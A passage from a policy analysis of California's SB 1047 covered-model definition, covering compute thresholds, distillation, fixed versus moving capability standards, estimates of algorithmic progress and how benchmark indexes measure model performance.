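The clause was also unclear about timing. Many of the duties began before training, when a developer has only a plan, but the clause described a model that "was trained". If a developer expected a strong model and got a disappointing one, the clause would still seem to cover it, because the test concerned what people could expect, not what happened. A model that turned out unexpectedly well would seem to fall outside it. A court might well have let the actual test results decide, but the drafters did not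 instruct it to. The word "reasonably" also brings in a legal standard, which has its own difficulties.

#### "Similar or greater performance"

The February draft said only "similar", so on a strict reading it did not cover a model much better than the 2024 standard. Adding "or greater" made clear that such models were covered.

The drafters still didn't specify how close a model's performance had to be to count as "similar". If the comparison model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, a model that answers 79% is surely similar and one that answers 40% surely isn't, but 72% is unclear. The drafters also didn't explain how to combine results from several benchmarks, even though a model might do better than the comparison model in coding, worse in science and equally well in mathematics.

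#### "In 2024"

The year named in the May text applies to the comparison model, which fixes the standard at what 10^26 operations could achieve in that year. That standard would fall further behind the best models over time.

It was unclear which 2024 model the drafters meant. Two developers can use the same compute and get very different results, and methods improved during the year. The threshold was "greater than" 10^26, so in principle the comparison could be a model trained with 10^27 operations. When the Senate voted, nobody was known to have trained a model above the threshold. A developer would have had to forecast its own model's performance and compare it with a forecast for a model that might never exist.

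#### "Benchmarks commonly used"

The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited this phrase when it criticised the definition as unclear, and asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used. The February draft had at least referred to industry practice and standard-setting organisations, but the March rewrite removed that reference without replacing it.

The phrase also does not specify a date. A developer applying the test in 2027 would not have known whether to use the benchmarks common in 2024 or those common in 2027. The comparison model, which dates from 2024, might have published scores on the older benchmarks but might never have been tested on the newer ones.

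### A distilled model under each wording

Distillation shows how much the March rewrite changed. The student model in the earlier example took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and its teacher took 1.2 × 10^26. Suppose the student does as well on the common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, and that without a teacher a developer would need 3 × 10^25 operations to reach that level, ten times what the student used.

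Under the February wording, the student is a covered model regardless of how little compute its training used. Its developer knows how good the teacher is and how much ability a student usually gains, so the developer can reasonably expect similar performance. If the student is weak on one benchmark, the provision about missing a single benchmark still covers it.

Even so, the student's developer might not have had the main duties, because those applied only to models that were not "derivative". The bill's definition of a derivative included copies of a model, modified or not, and combinations of a model with other software. It excluded any "entirely independently trained" model. The student is not a copy, since it has its own weights. But it learned everything from the teacher's text, so it is hard to call its training entirely independent. The list of derivatives was not exhaustive, so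 a lawyer could argue that the definition also covered distilled models.

If that argument succeeded, most of the responsibility would fall on the teacher model's developer. Unless the developer could rule out dangerous abilities before training, it needed a safety protocol. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not enable a derivative model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. That may be fair if the same company made both models, but it is harder to justify if a competitor distilled the teacher by collecting its answers over the internet.

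Under the May wording, the student is probably not a covered model. Its 3 × 10^24 operations are a tenth of what a developer would normally need, so the compute is not "sufficiently large" to support the expectation. The good performance comes from the teacher. Adding the 10^25 operations the teacher used to write the training text brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, still less than half of what is normally needed. The total would pass 10^26 only if it included the teacher's own training, and then the plain compute test would cover the student without the expectation clause.

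The better reading is that the clause covered improvements in how efficiently developers use compute, but not abilities that a model acquires from another model. Distillation is arguably covered, because it is a training method, the drafters wanted the clause to keep up with better methods, and 3 × 10^24 operations are enough to produce this performance with a good teacher. But with a strong enough teacher, a developer can reach a given level with very little compute of its own, so counting distillation would leave the words "sufficiently large" with almost no effect. On the narrower reading, the March rewrite no longer covered one of the cheapest ways to make a capable model.

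### The argument in 2024

The bill's critics mainly complained that developers could not tell which models the definition covered, and that it would eventually burden small companies and people who publish open models, whose weights anyone can download.

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. It predicted that thresholds like the bill's would be obsolete within a year, and objected that the bill treated a model's size as a measure of its risk. On that view, the definition was both too broad, because it covered large models from responsible developers, and too narrow, because it missed small malicious ones. The prediction about obsolescence was odd, since the expectation clause was an attempt to prevent it.

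The committee was sympathetic to the bill, but it agreed that the definition lacked clarity, and Wiener promised to improve it.

Other critics focused on whom the bill would cover. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Eric He that it put an unfair burden on start-ups. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought the definition was too broad and warned that it could turn well-meaning developers into criminals. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that the bill would outlaw open models. Neil Chilson, a technology-policy analyst, called the expectation clause anti-competitive because a company that found a cheaper way to match the largest models would still face the same compliance costs as the developers of those models.

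Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who defended the bill at length, read the clause as narrow. He thought it probably covered none of the models then available, and certainly none of the open ones. The only open model he thought might come close was a large version of Meta's Llama 3, then still in training. By his reading, developers who fine-tuned someone else's model would have to do almost nothing to comply, because their models were derivative.

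He also argued that the words "general performance" kept the clause from covering specialized models. The clause would have been too broad, he thought, if a high score on any one benchmark were enough, but it required an overall judgement. He took the comparison with 2024 to mean what a state-of-the-art training run of 10^26 operations would have achieved that year. On that reading, a company that wasted 10^26 operations on a model no better than GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, would not lower the standard for other developers.

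Mowshowitz was right about the models of 2024, and claims that the bill would immediately cover ordinary start-ups were wrong. But the critics had the stronger argument about the clause's uncertainty. Even Mowshowitz wanted the drafters to state more plainly which 2024 performance they meant, and at what date in the year. A company that risks a large fine needs a definition it can apply without a sympathetic reader to explain the comparison.

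The two sides disagreed less about later years than they seemed to. Mowshowitz accepted that smaller models might reach the 2024 standard by 2027, and that the clause would then apply to many more companies. He didn't see this as a fault, because a model with dangerous abilities is no safer if it was trained with 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. Chilson saw the same result as a penalty on efficiency. Mowshowitz's position is hard to reject if the abilities at the 2024 standard are dangerous in anyone's hands, but if they turn out to be harmless, Chilson's complaint is much stronger, because the law would impose costs on efficient companies with little benefit to safety.

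Some supporters of the bill also argued against the clause. A plain compute threshold is simpler, so companies have less to fear from it. Developers can raise benchmark scores without making a model much more capable, and disputes over scores would be messy. Models covered by a plain threshold also stay expensive for longer, because the price of computation falls more slowly than the amount of computation needed for a given performance.

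### The $100 million floor

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Fifteen days later, the Assembly amendments removed the expectation clause and defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations for which "the cost of that quantity of computing power would exceed one hundred million dollars". The developer was to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed" at the time of training. The word "reasonably" remained in the definition, but it now applied to a price, which a company can look up.

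After the change, the California Legislature's June text still let a developer seek an exemption by comparing its model with others on the benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)", although subdivision (f) no longer mentioned any benchmarks.

Wiener and the bill's sponsors, chiefly the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, did not clearly explain in public why the clause was dropped. The most likely reason is that a cost floor addressed both of the critics' complaints. With a floor, a company with a $20 million computing budget could be certain that the bill didn't apply to its models, now or in five years. The expectation clause couldn't offer that certainty because it was meant to cover models that had become cheaper to train.

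The bill's supporters soon cited the new assurance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, sought to correct misconceptions about the bill, first by stating that it affected only models costing over $100 million in computing power. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have few or no new duties. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, described the cost test as a way to exclude small companies' models.

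The Assembly committee thought that as methods improved, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of causing critical harm. It therefore proposed letting a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027. The California Legislature kept a version of that power in the final bill, but the agency could not change the $100 million floor.

That restriction would have made the power nearly useless for the purpose the expectation clause had served. At the earlier estimate of $112 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million pays for about 9 × 10^25. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a model trained with just over that many operations would have cost about $11 million, and the $100 million floor would still have excluded it. The distilled student cost even less, at about $3.4 million. The agency could have removed models from the law by raising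 the threshold, but it could have added hardly any by lowering it. The committee noticed part of this difficulty, acknowledging that the legislature might have to act again if the cost of a dangerous 10^26 model fell below $100 million.

The argument about small developers also continued despite the floor. In August, long after the expectation clause had been removed, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would harm smaller developers already at a disadvantage to the technology giants (Fortune, 2024). Both houses passed the final version at the end of that month. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and Foley & Lardner noted that his concerns included which models the bill covered.

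## A fixed year's frontier or a moving one

The expectation clause compared every later model with a model from 2024. This is a fixed frontier, a standard that stays at one year's level of performance even as the best models improve. A moving frontier compares each model with the best ones at the time someone applies the test.

If the frontier is fixed at one year's level, a model that meets the standard will always meet it, and the law covers more models each year as more developers can afford to build them. If the frontier moves, the law stops covering older models as better ones arrive, even though the older models are as capable as before.

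Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, scores 138.7 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The index gives higher scores to 40 models released by the end of that year, counting updated versions separately. A law that fixed its standard at Grok 3's level would have gone from covering a few models to covering 41 in under a year.

### A comparison model that nobody had built

The clause described a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", but no such model was publicly known that year. Grok 3, released in 2025, is a natural stand-in for the clause's standard because it was the first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI may well have done part of the training before 2025, but the drafters didn't specify whether a run that spans two years counts.

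A developer would therefore have had to imagine a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 as the comparison, and it could be the best that anyone could have built, a typical one or a poor one. Mowshowitz assumes a state-of-the-art run, which is the sensible reading, but the text didn't require it.

The capability standard is higher if it is based on the best model of 2024 than if it is based on the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scores 142.3 on Epoch AI's index, 3.5 points above Grok 3. The leading score rose by about 12 points over the following 11 months, so the gap amounts to roughly three months of progress. If a company had applied o1's kind of reinforcement learning to a 10^26-FLOP base model in 2024, the result would presumably have been better than either model.

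The answer also depends on the comparison model's later training. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training V3. On the index, a March 2025 version of V3 scores 136.5, the original R1 scores 139.3, and a May 2025 update of R1 scores 141.7. A comparison model "of 2024" could have the later training that was usual in 2024, the best any company had that year, or whatever its developer added afterwards. The last option would let the standard rise after 2024, which would defeat the purpose of naming a year.

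### The compute line the clause implied

Even if developers and officials had agreed on a comparison model, the implied compute threshold would have fallen as training methods improved, because the May wording covered any model whose compute was "sufficiently large" to expect similar performance.

To find that threshold, let g be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If g is 3, a developer needs a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. After one year, matching the 2024 model takes 10^26 / 3 operations, after two years 10^26 / 9, and after t years:

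implied threshold = 10^26 / g^t

Conversely, multiplying a model's actual compute by g^t gives its effective compute, the amount that 2024 methods would have needed for the same result. If g is 3, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2026 has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^26, so the clause would have covered it, though the plain 10^26 threshold would not.

The table gives the implied threshold for two values of g. The costs use the earlier assumptions of $2 per chip-hour and an H100 chip running at half its peak speed, and they ignore any fall in the price of computation.

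| Year | Threshold if g = 3 | Cost | Threshold if g = 6 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $112 million | 10^26 | $112 million |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $4.1 million | 4.6 × 10^23 | $520,000 |
| 2030 | 1.4 × 10^23 | $150,000 | 2.1 × 10^21 | $2,400 |

By 2027, a start-up with a modest budget could train a covered model. By 2030, at the slower rate, the compute needed to meet the 2024 standard would be close to 10^23 operations, the European Commission's usual minimum for treating a model as general-purpose. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 operations. Most of them used older methods and would have fallen short of the 2024 standard, but the count shows that many developers can already afford a run of that size.

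The choice of g matters more each year. Doubling it from 3 to 6 lowers the threshold by a factor of 8 in 2027 and 64 in 2030.

Heim and Koessler considered effective compute as a regulatory measure and advised against it for now. Researchers hadn't agreed on which measure of performance to hold constant, or when in a model's development to measure it. Outsiders would also need proprietary information to check a company's figure. Heim and Koessler thought effective compute was better suited to companies' internal use, for instance to decide when a model in training is due for another round of safety tests. SB 1047's drafters had written an effective-compute test without using the term or saying how to calculate it.

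### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

Researchers cannot observe g directly. They have to distinguish gains due to better methods from gains due to more compute, which is difficult because methods have improved as compute has grown.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

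C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, since these share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), and the average k was 0.168. They then used this k to calculate b for every other model. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

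The result is sensitive to k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress, and g comes out higher. The LLaMA 2 models alone imply about a fourfold gain each year, and the LLaMA 3.1 models about a twentyfold gain. Allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. Across that range, the clause's threshold for 2027 would be anywhere from 10^26, its starting value, down to 8 × 10^20.

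Other methods give different estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of language models that put the gain at 2.83 times a year between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. This measures efficiency in use, which may differ from efficiency in training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes a guess of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 6.

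The highest estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 60 each year, which means it halves every two months. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The method was to fix a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast that minimum fell.

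The expectation clause concerned catching up with a fixed level, so this last method comes closest to what a developer would have had to know. But the model that reaches a given level with the least compute may have been distilled from a larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for that reason. Their calculation fits the May wording better if the clause covered gains in efficiency but not abilities gained through distillation.

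A value of g between 3 and 6 is reasonable, but only as a working assumption. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten, and most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. g may also change over time, given the faster progress since April 2024 and METR's later finding about Anthropic.

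The choice of comparison model adds a smaller uncertainty. Ho and colleagues' average k, converted to Epoch AI's scale, implies that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points. The 3.5-point gap between Grok 3 and o1 therefore corresponds to about 2.4 times as much compute, so using o1 as the standard instead of Grok 3 would raise the implied threshold by that factor in every year.

### Small training runs may gain less

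The formula assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the improvements helped by less than a factor of two each, and about equally at every size they tried.

The big exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which almost all current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012 from all the methods they considered. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20 times.

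The rate also depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large "mixture of experts" models, a sparse type of transformer. Measured against the LSTM, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary dense transformer, they remain twice as efficient throughout, so the growth rate is zero. A regulator who took g from a study with an old baseline could greatly overstate how fast current methods were improving.

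This evidence is limited because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the work excludes reinforcement learning and everything else developed since 2023. But a survey described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found a similar pattern, in which the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

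If methods help large runs more than small ones, the lowest figures in the table are too low. A threshold of 2.1 × 10^21 operations would mean that in 2030 a model with 1 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens could match the 2024 standard. A model that small has little room to store facts, and a developer who managed it would probably have used a larger model to help train it. The implied threshold would still fall, but more slowly as it got lower, and nobody yet knows by how much.

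### The argument for a fixed standard

Supporters of a fixed standard start from Mowshowitz's point that a dangerous ability stays dangerous when it becomes cheap. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the harm to victims is the same whether training the model cost $100 million or $1 million.

This is hard to dispute on its own terms, and falling prices strengthen the argument because they let more people use the ability. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. However, the danger also depends on defences. A model that can exploit last year's software flaws is less of a threat once companies have fixed them. Biological threats are harder to defend against in this way, because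 the human immune system can't be patched like software.

The argument also holds only if the standard is set at a dangerous level, and the case for the expectation clause was weaker on this point. Scott Wiener defended 10^26 as one step above models that had shown warning signs but no hazardous abilities. The 2024 standard therefore marked where to start testing, and nobody knew whether models at that level would be dangerous.

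A standard fixed at a specific dangerous ability avoids this problem. Companies mostly use such standards in their own safety policies, according to the *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund to work on frontier safety. One example in the brief is a model that can provide clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. A general benchmark score from 2024 is a much poorer guide to whether a model can do that.

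Finally, the argument depends on the duties doing some good after the ability has spread, and this is its weakest part. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, and R1 scores slightly above Grok 3, so anyone could download a model at about the clause's standard before the first known 10^26 model came out. Testing the next such model doesn't remove R1 from people's computers. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the extreme case and concludes that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A fixed standard could then be impossible to enforce even if it correctly identified every dangerous model.

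### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States had a similar experience when it restricted sales of powerful computers to certain countries because the machines could help design nuclear weapons and break codes. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. Unlike training compute, this was a measure of a machine's speed. The President could raise the limit only after giving Congress 180 days' notice.

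Within two years, ordinary products had reached the limit. In July 1999 President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500, but the waiting period delayed it until the following January. Before the increase took effect, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the old limit, and used the export restrictions in a television advertisement. By early 2002 the limit was 190,000, which was 95 times the figure Congress had chosen.

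By 2002, the restriction mainly inconvenienced American exporters, because people could buy computers as fast as the restricted ones almost anywhere. A supporter of a fixed standard could still say that the danger hadn't changed, since a computer that was useful for weapons design in 1997 was just as useful five years later. The restriction used a clear number throughout, so vague drafting didn't cause its failure.

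Export controls are an imperfect comparison for AI rules. They try to keep a product away from certain buyers, and they fail once those buyers can get it elsewhere. Duties to test a model and protect its weights can still be useful when similar models exist, for example if the new one will have far more users. The comparison holds better for procedure. A 180-day wait was too long for a technology whose performance doubled every year or two, and California can change SB 53's threshold only by passing another law.

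### The argument for a moving standard

Supporters of a moving standard reply that society adapts. Once an ability has been widely available for some time, companies fix vulnerable software, banks learn to recognise new kinds of fraud, and officials find out which feared harms happen. Heim and Koessler argue that gains in algorithmic efficiency set only the upper limit on how fast a compute threshold should fall. If society gets better at coping, or if AI helps defenders more than attackers, the threshold should fall more slowly, stay where it is, or even rise.

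Their argument depends on how long adaptation takes, which a moving standard doesn't measure. The frontier moves as fast as AI research does. A software company may fix a flaw within weeks, whereas replacing a power grid's control systems takes years. If research speeds up but grid upgrades don't, a twelve-month rule will release models from regulation before the grid is ready for them.

The other main reason for a moving standard is to keep regulators watching what is new. Nobody knows what the next generation of models will be able to do, and general abilities usually appear first in the best models. Concentrating on those models lets a regulator with a small staff examine them properly.

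This is a good argument for testing and reporting duties, but it doesn't justify dropping every duty once a model is a year old. People find new uses for existing models and connect them to new tools. A company that reaches last year's level may also be less careful than the first to get there, with weaker security and no experience of the risks. Under a moving standard, it would have no duties for that model.

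A moving standard is therefore better for discovering new dangers, while a fixed one is better for dangers that testers have already found but society hasn't learned to handle. The expectation clause used a fixed standard to discover new dangers. It offered reasonable protection in 2024, but by 2030 most of the models it covered would have had abilities that regulators had known about for years.

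### Within a year of the best

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* statement contains the best-known moving definition. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum made the category wider than the current state of the art so that companies slightly behind the leaders could take part.

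*Frontier AI Auditing* uses a similar rule to decide which AI products external auditors should examine. It covers general-purpose models and systems whose scores across many general benchmarks are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". Including systems matters because a company can improve a product considerably by adding tools and software around the same model.

The two rules can also differ when a company keeps its best model to itself. Under the Forum's wording, only widely deployed models raise the standard, so a secret model doesn't raise it for other companies. "State-of-the-art" could include the secret model, in which case other companies would have to compare their products with something they had never seen.

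Epoch AI's index shows how such rules work, if its scores serve as the test and its dates as the start of wide deployment. At the end of 2025, o1 was the best model that was at least a year old. Twenty-five models scored higher, and o1 also qualified because it outperformed every other model that old. That makes 26 frontier models, compared with 41 under a standard fixed at Grok 3's level. By early December 2026, the best model at least a year old was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0, and it was the only one of the 41 that still qualified. The fixed standard would have kept all 41 and added every similar or better model released since.

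Some of these results are very close. Claude Sonnet 4 beat o1 by 0.02 points, but both scores are uncertain by several points in either direction. A company shouldn't gain or lose legal duties over a difference like that, so a law would need a margin or an official list.

The number of systems a twelve-month rule covers also depends on the pace of progress. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that very few systems would be in scope if growth in general capability scores slowed, and that more would be if it sped up. A year of fast progress spans a wide range of performance, so many models fall within it, but when progress is slow, a model only slightly worse than the leader may be more than a year behind. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts these problems because its definition is meant to focus on actual capability for research and policy discussion, and it recommends making any legal version easy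 to change.

The EU's AI Act also refers to the "most advanced" models without naming a year, which Heim and Koessler read as a moving standard. In the United States, the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks. The agency would consult companies and update the definition regularly. This would be more flexible than writing "12 months" into a statute, but companies would have to plan around a definition that officials could change.

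### Thresholds relative to the largest training run

A moving standard can also use compute. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that rises automatically with the largest training run so far, for example by staying at a tenth of that run's compute. They would still let regulators adjust it as they learned more about the risks.

Such a rule keeps the number of models fairly steady. In Epoch AI's median scenario, developers release 11 notable models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Kumar and Manning's forecast for a relative threshold is slightly higher. With a fixed threshold of 10^26, Epoch AI's median scenario has about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The uncertainty is large in both cases. Epoch AI's low and high scenarios for 2030 give 3 and 56 models above the relative threshold, and 61 and 528 above the fixed one.

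Forecasters have not published comparable figures for the twelve-month rules. These rules would probably cover more models than a relative compute threshold, since 26 models qualified at the end of 2025 in the example above. However, that count included several versions of the same model.

A relative compute threshold quickly diverges from the threshold implied by the expectation clause. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise at the same rate. If g is 3, the clause's implied threshold would fall to a third of its value each year, and the ratio between the two would grow 15-fold annually. If both started at 10^26, after three years the relative threshold would be 1.25 × 10^28 and the clause's would be 3.7 × 10^24.

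The relative threshold could miss many capable models between those two figures. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations while another company trains a model with 10^28, the larger run would exempt Anthropic's model, however good it was. A single very large run could leave its developer as the only company with a covered model.

A relative threshold would also make it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law applied to them. A company would need to know not only its own plans, as under a fixed threshold, but also how much compute its largest competitor had used, which companies now often keep secret. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish a new threshold every January, which would give developers a firm number for the year ahead.

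## Measuring general performance with benchmarks

Both fixed and moving standards require someone to show that one model performs about as well as another. To apply SB 1047's "similar or greater performance" test, a regulator would need an agreed set of benchmarks, scores for both models under the same conditions, a way to combine conflicting results, and a margin of error. The bill referred only to "benchmarks commonly used".

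### Which benchmarks, and who picks them

In January 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU-Pro (questions in many academic subjects) from its main index and added tests of factual reliability, practical tasks from 44 professions, and research problems in physics. The best score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, though no model had become worse. A developer applying SB 1047's clause that month could have defended either set of tests as "commonly used".

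In practice, the people who compile such indexes help decide which benchmarks matter, as do AI companies when they choose which results to report at a model's launch. The journalist Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the companies have stopped reporting results on MMLU, an older exam that was once widely quoted. They presumably stopped because the scores were no longer rising. But if a law referred to common benchmarks, a company would also have a reason to drop a test on which its model did too well. If its competitors did the same, the test would no longer be common.

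For its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out Elo-style rankings, which rate models against each other as in chess, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. These choices are reasonable for research, but another compiler could reasonably choose differently.

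The choice of benchmarks can determine which of two models counts as better. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. If Astra were the legal standard, Fable 5.1 would exceed it on software but fall short overall.

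A regulator could settle which benchmarks to use by publishing an official list and updating it every year. But companies withdraw old models from sale. Under a fixed standard, a regulator that wanted to run OpenAI's o1 on a 2027 test might therefore have to ask OpenAI for a copy.

### Saturation

When researchers published MMLU in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Timothy Lee explains that a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The benchmark is saturated, since the best models all score so close to this ceiling that the differences between them could be noise.

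GPT-4.1 looks only slightly better than GPT-4o on MMLU, with a score 1.5 percentage points higher, but it scores almost 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the 9-point difference amounts to more than seven months of progress.

Harder replacement benchmarks don't stay difficult for long either. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems in four tiers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026. In June, its successor Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on that tier and 87% on the three easier ones, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

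Saturation is less of a problem for a fixed standard than for a moving one. If the comparison model scored 60% on a test in 2024 and a new model scores 99%, the new model is plainly better, even if the test can't measure by how much. Saturation matters more when the comparison model was itself near the maximum score, as the best models of 2024 were on MMLU, because a much weaker model could then appear to match it. A moving standard always has this problem, because its comparison models are always the best available.

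### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins the tests

The index deals with saturation by linking old tests to new ones. Suppose a 2024 model took only an easy test, a 2026 model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so the index can compare the other two models even though they never answered the same questions. The index has many such links because it covers many models and 41 benchmarks.

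The mathematics comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

A model's capability is its score on the index. A benchmark's difficulty is on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals that difficulty should score 50% on the benchmark. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. Epoch AI estimates all three together by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores.

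Two of the benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI of abstract visual puzzles. The equation gives these expected scores:

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

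For the model at 150, the calculation for ARC-AGI is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97, and the logistic of 0.97 is 0.72.

ARC-AGI is very good at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it stops being useful for models well above that level. Moving from 145 to 150 on the index raises the expected score by 24 percentage points, whereas moving from 170 to 174 raises it by less than half a percentage point. At 14 index points a year, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and in about two and a half years on WeirdML.

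To place a new model, the equation has to run backwards:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose a model scores 60% on WeirdML and 70% on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score alone implies a capability of 150.5, and the ARC-AGI score 149.4. If the two tests are equally noisy, the best combined estimate is about 149.6, because ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply with capability at this level and so get roughly six times as much weight. At that capability, the model would be expected to score 58% on WeirdML and 71% on ARC-AGI. The method treats the small differences from its actual scores as noise.

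The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Those two models have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

Scores close to 100% need special care because the curve is nearly flat there. The method records a perfect result as 99.9%. If it used 99% instead, a perfect result on a test as steep as ARC-AGI would, taken alone, imply a capability 11 points lower. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still matters, although a model's other results reduce the effect. A technical decision like this, which few people outside the field would notice, could determine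 whether a model falls above or below a legal threshold.

### Leaked questions

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet and then in training data. A model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability being tested, a problem researchers call contamination.

Suppose a model would answer 60% of a 100-question test correctly without having seen the questions, but 20 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. It gets those 20 right, plus 60% of the other 80, and scores 68%. The extra 8 percentage points are worth 1.7 index points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 4.4 on one as shallow as WeirdML. At the recent rate of progress, a gain of 4.4 points takes nearly four months. One contaminated test among dozens has a much smaller effect on the overall index, but leaks affect many popular tests at once.

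MMLU's answer key contains errors, so a model that scores well above 93% must be repeating some of them, which suggests that it has seen the key.

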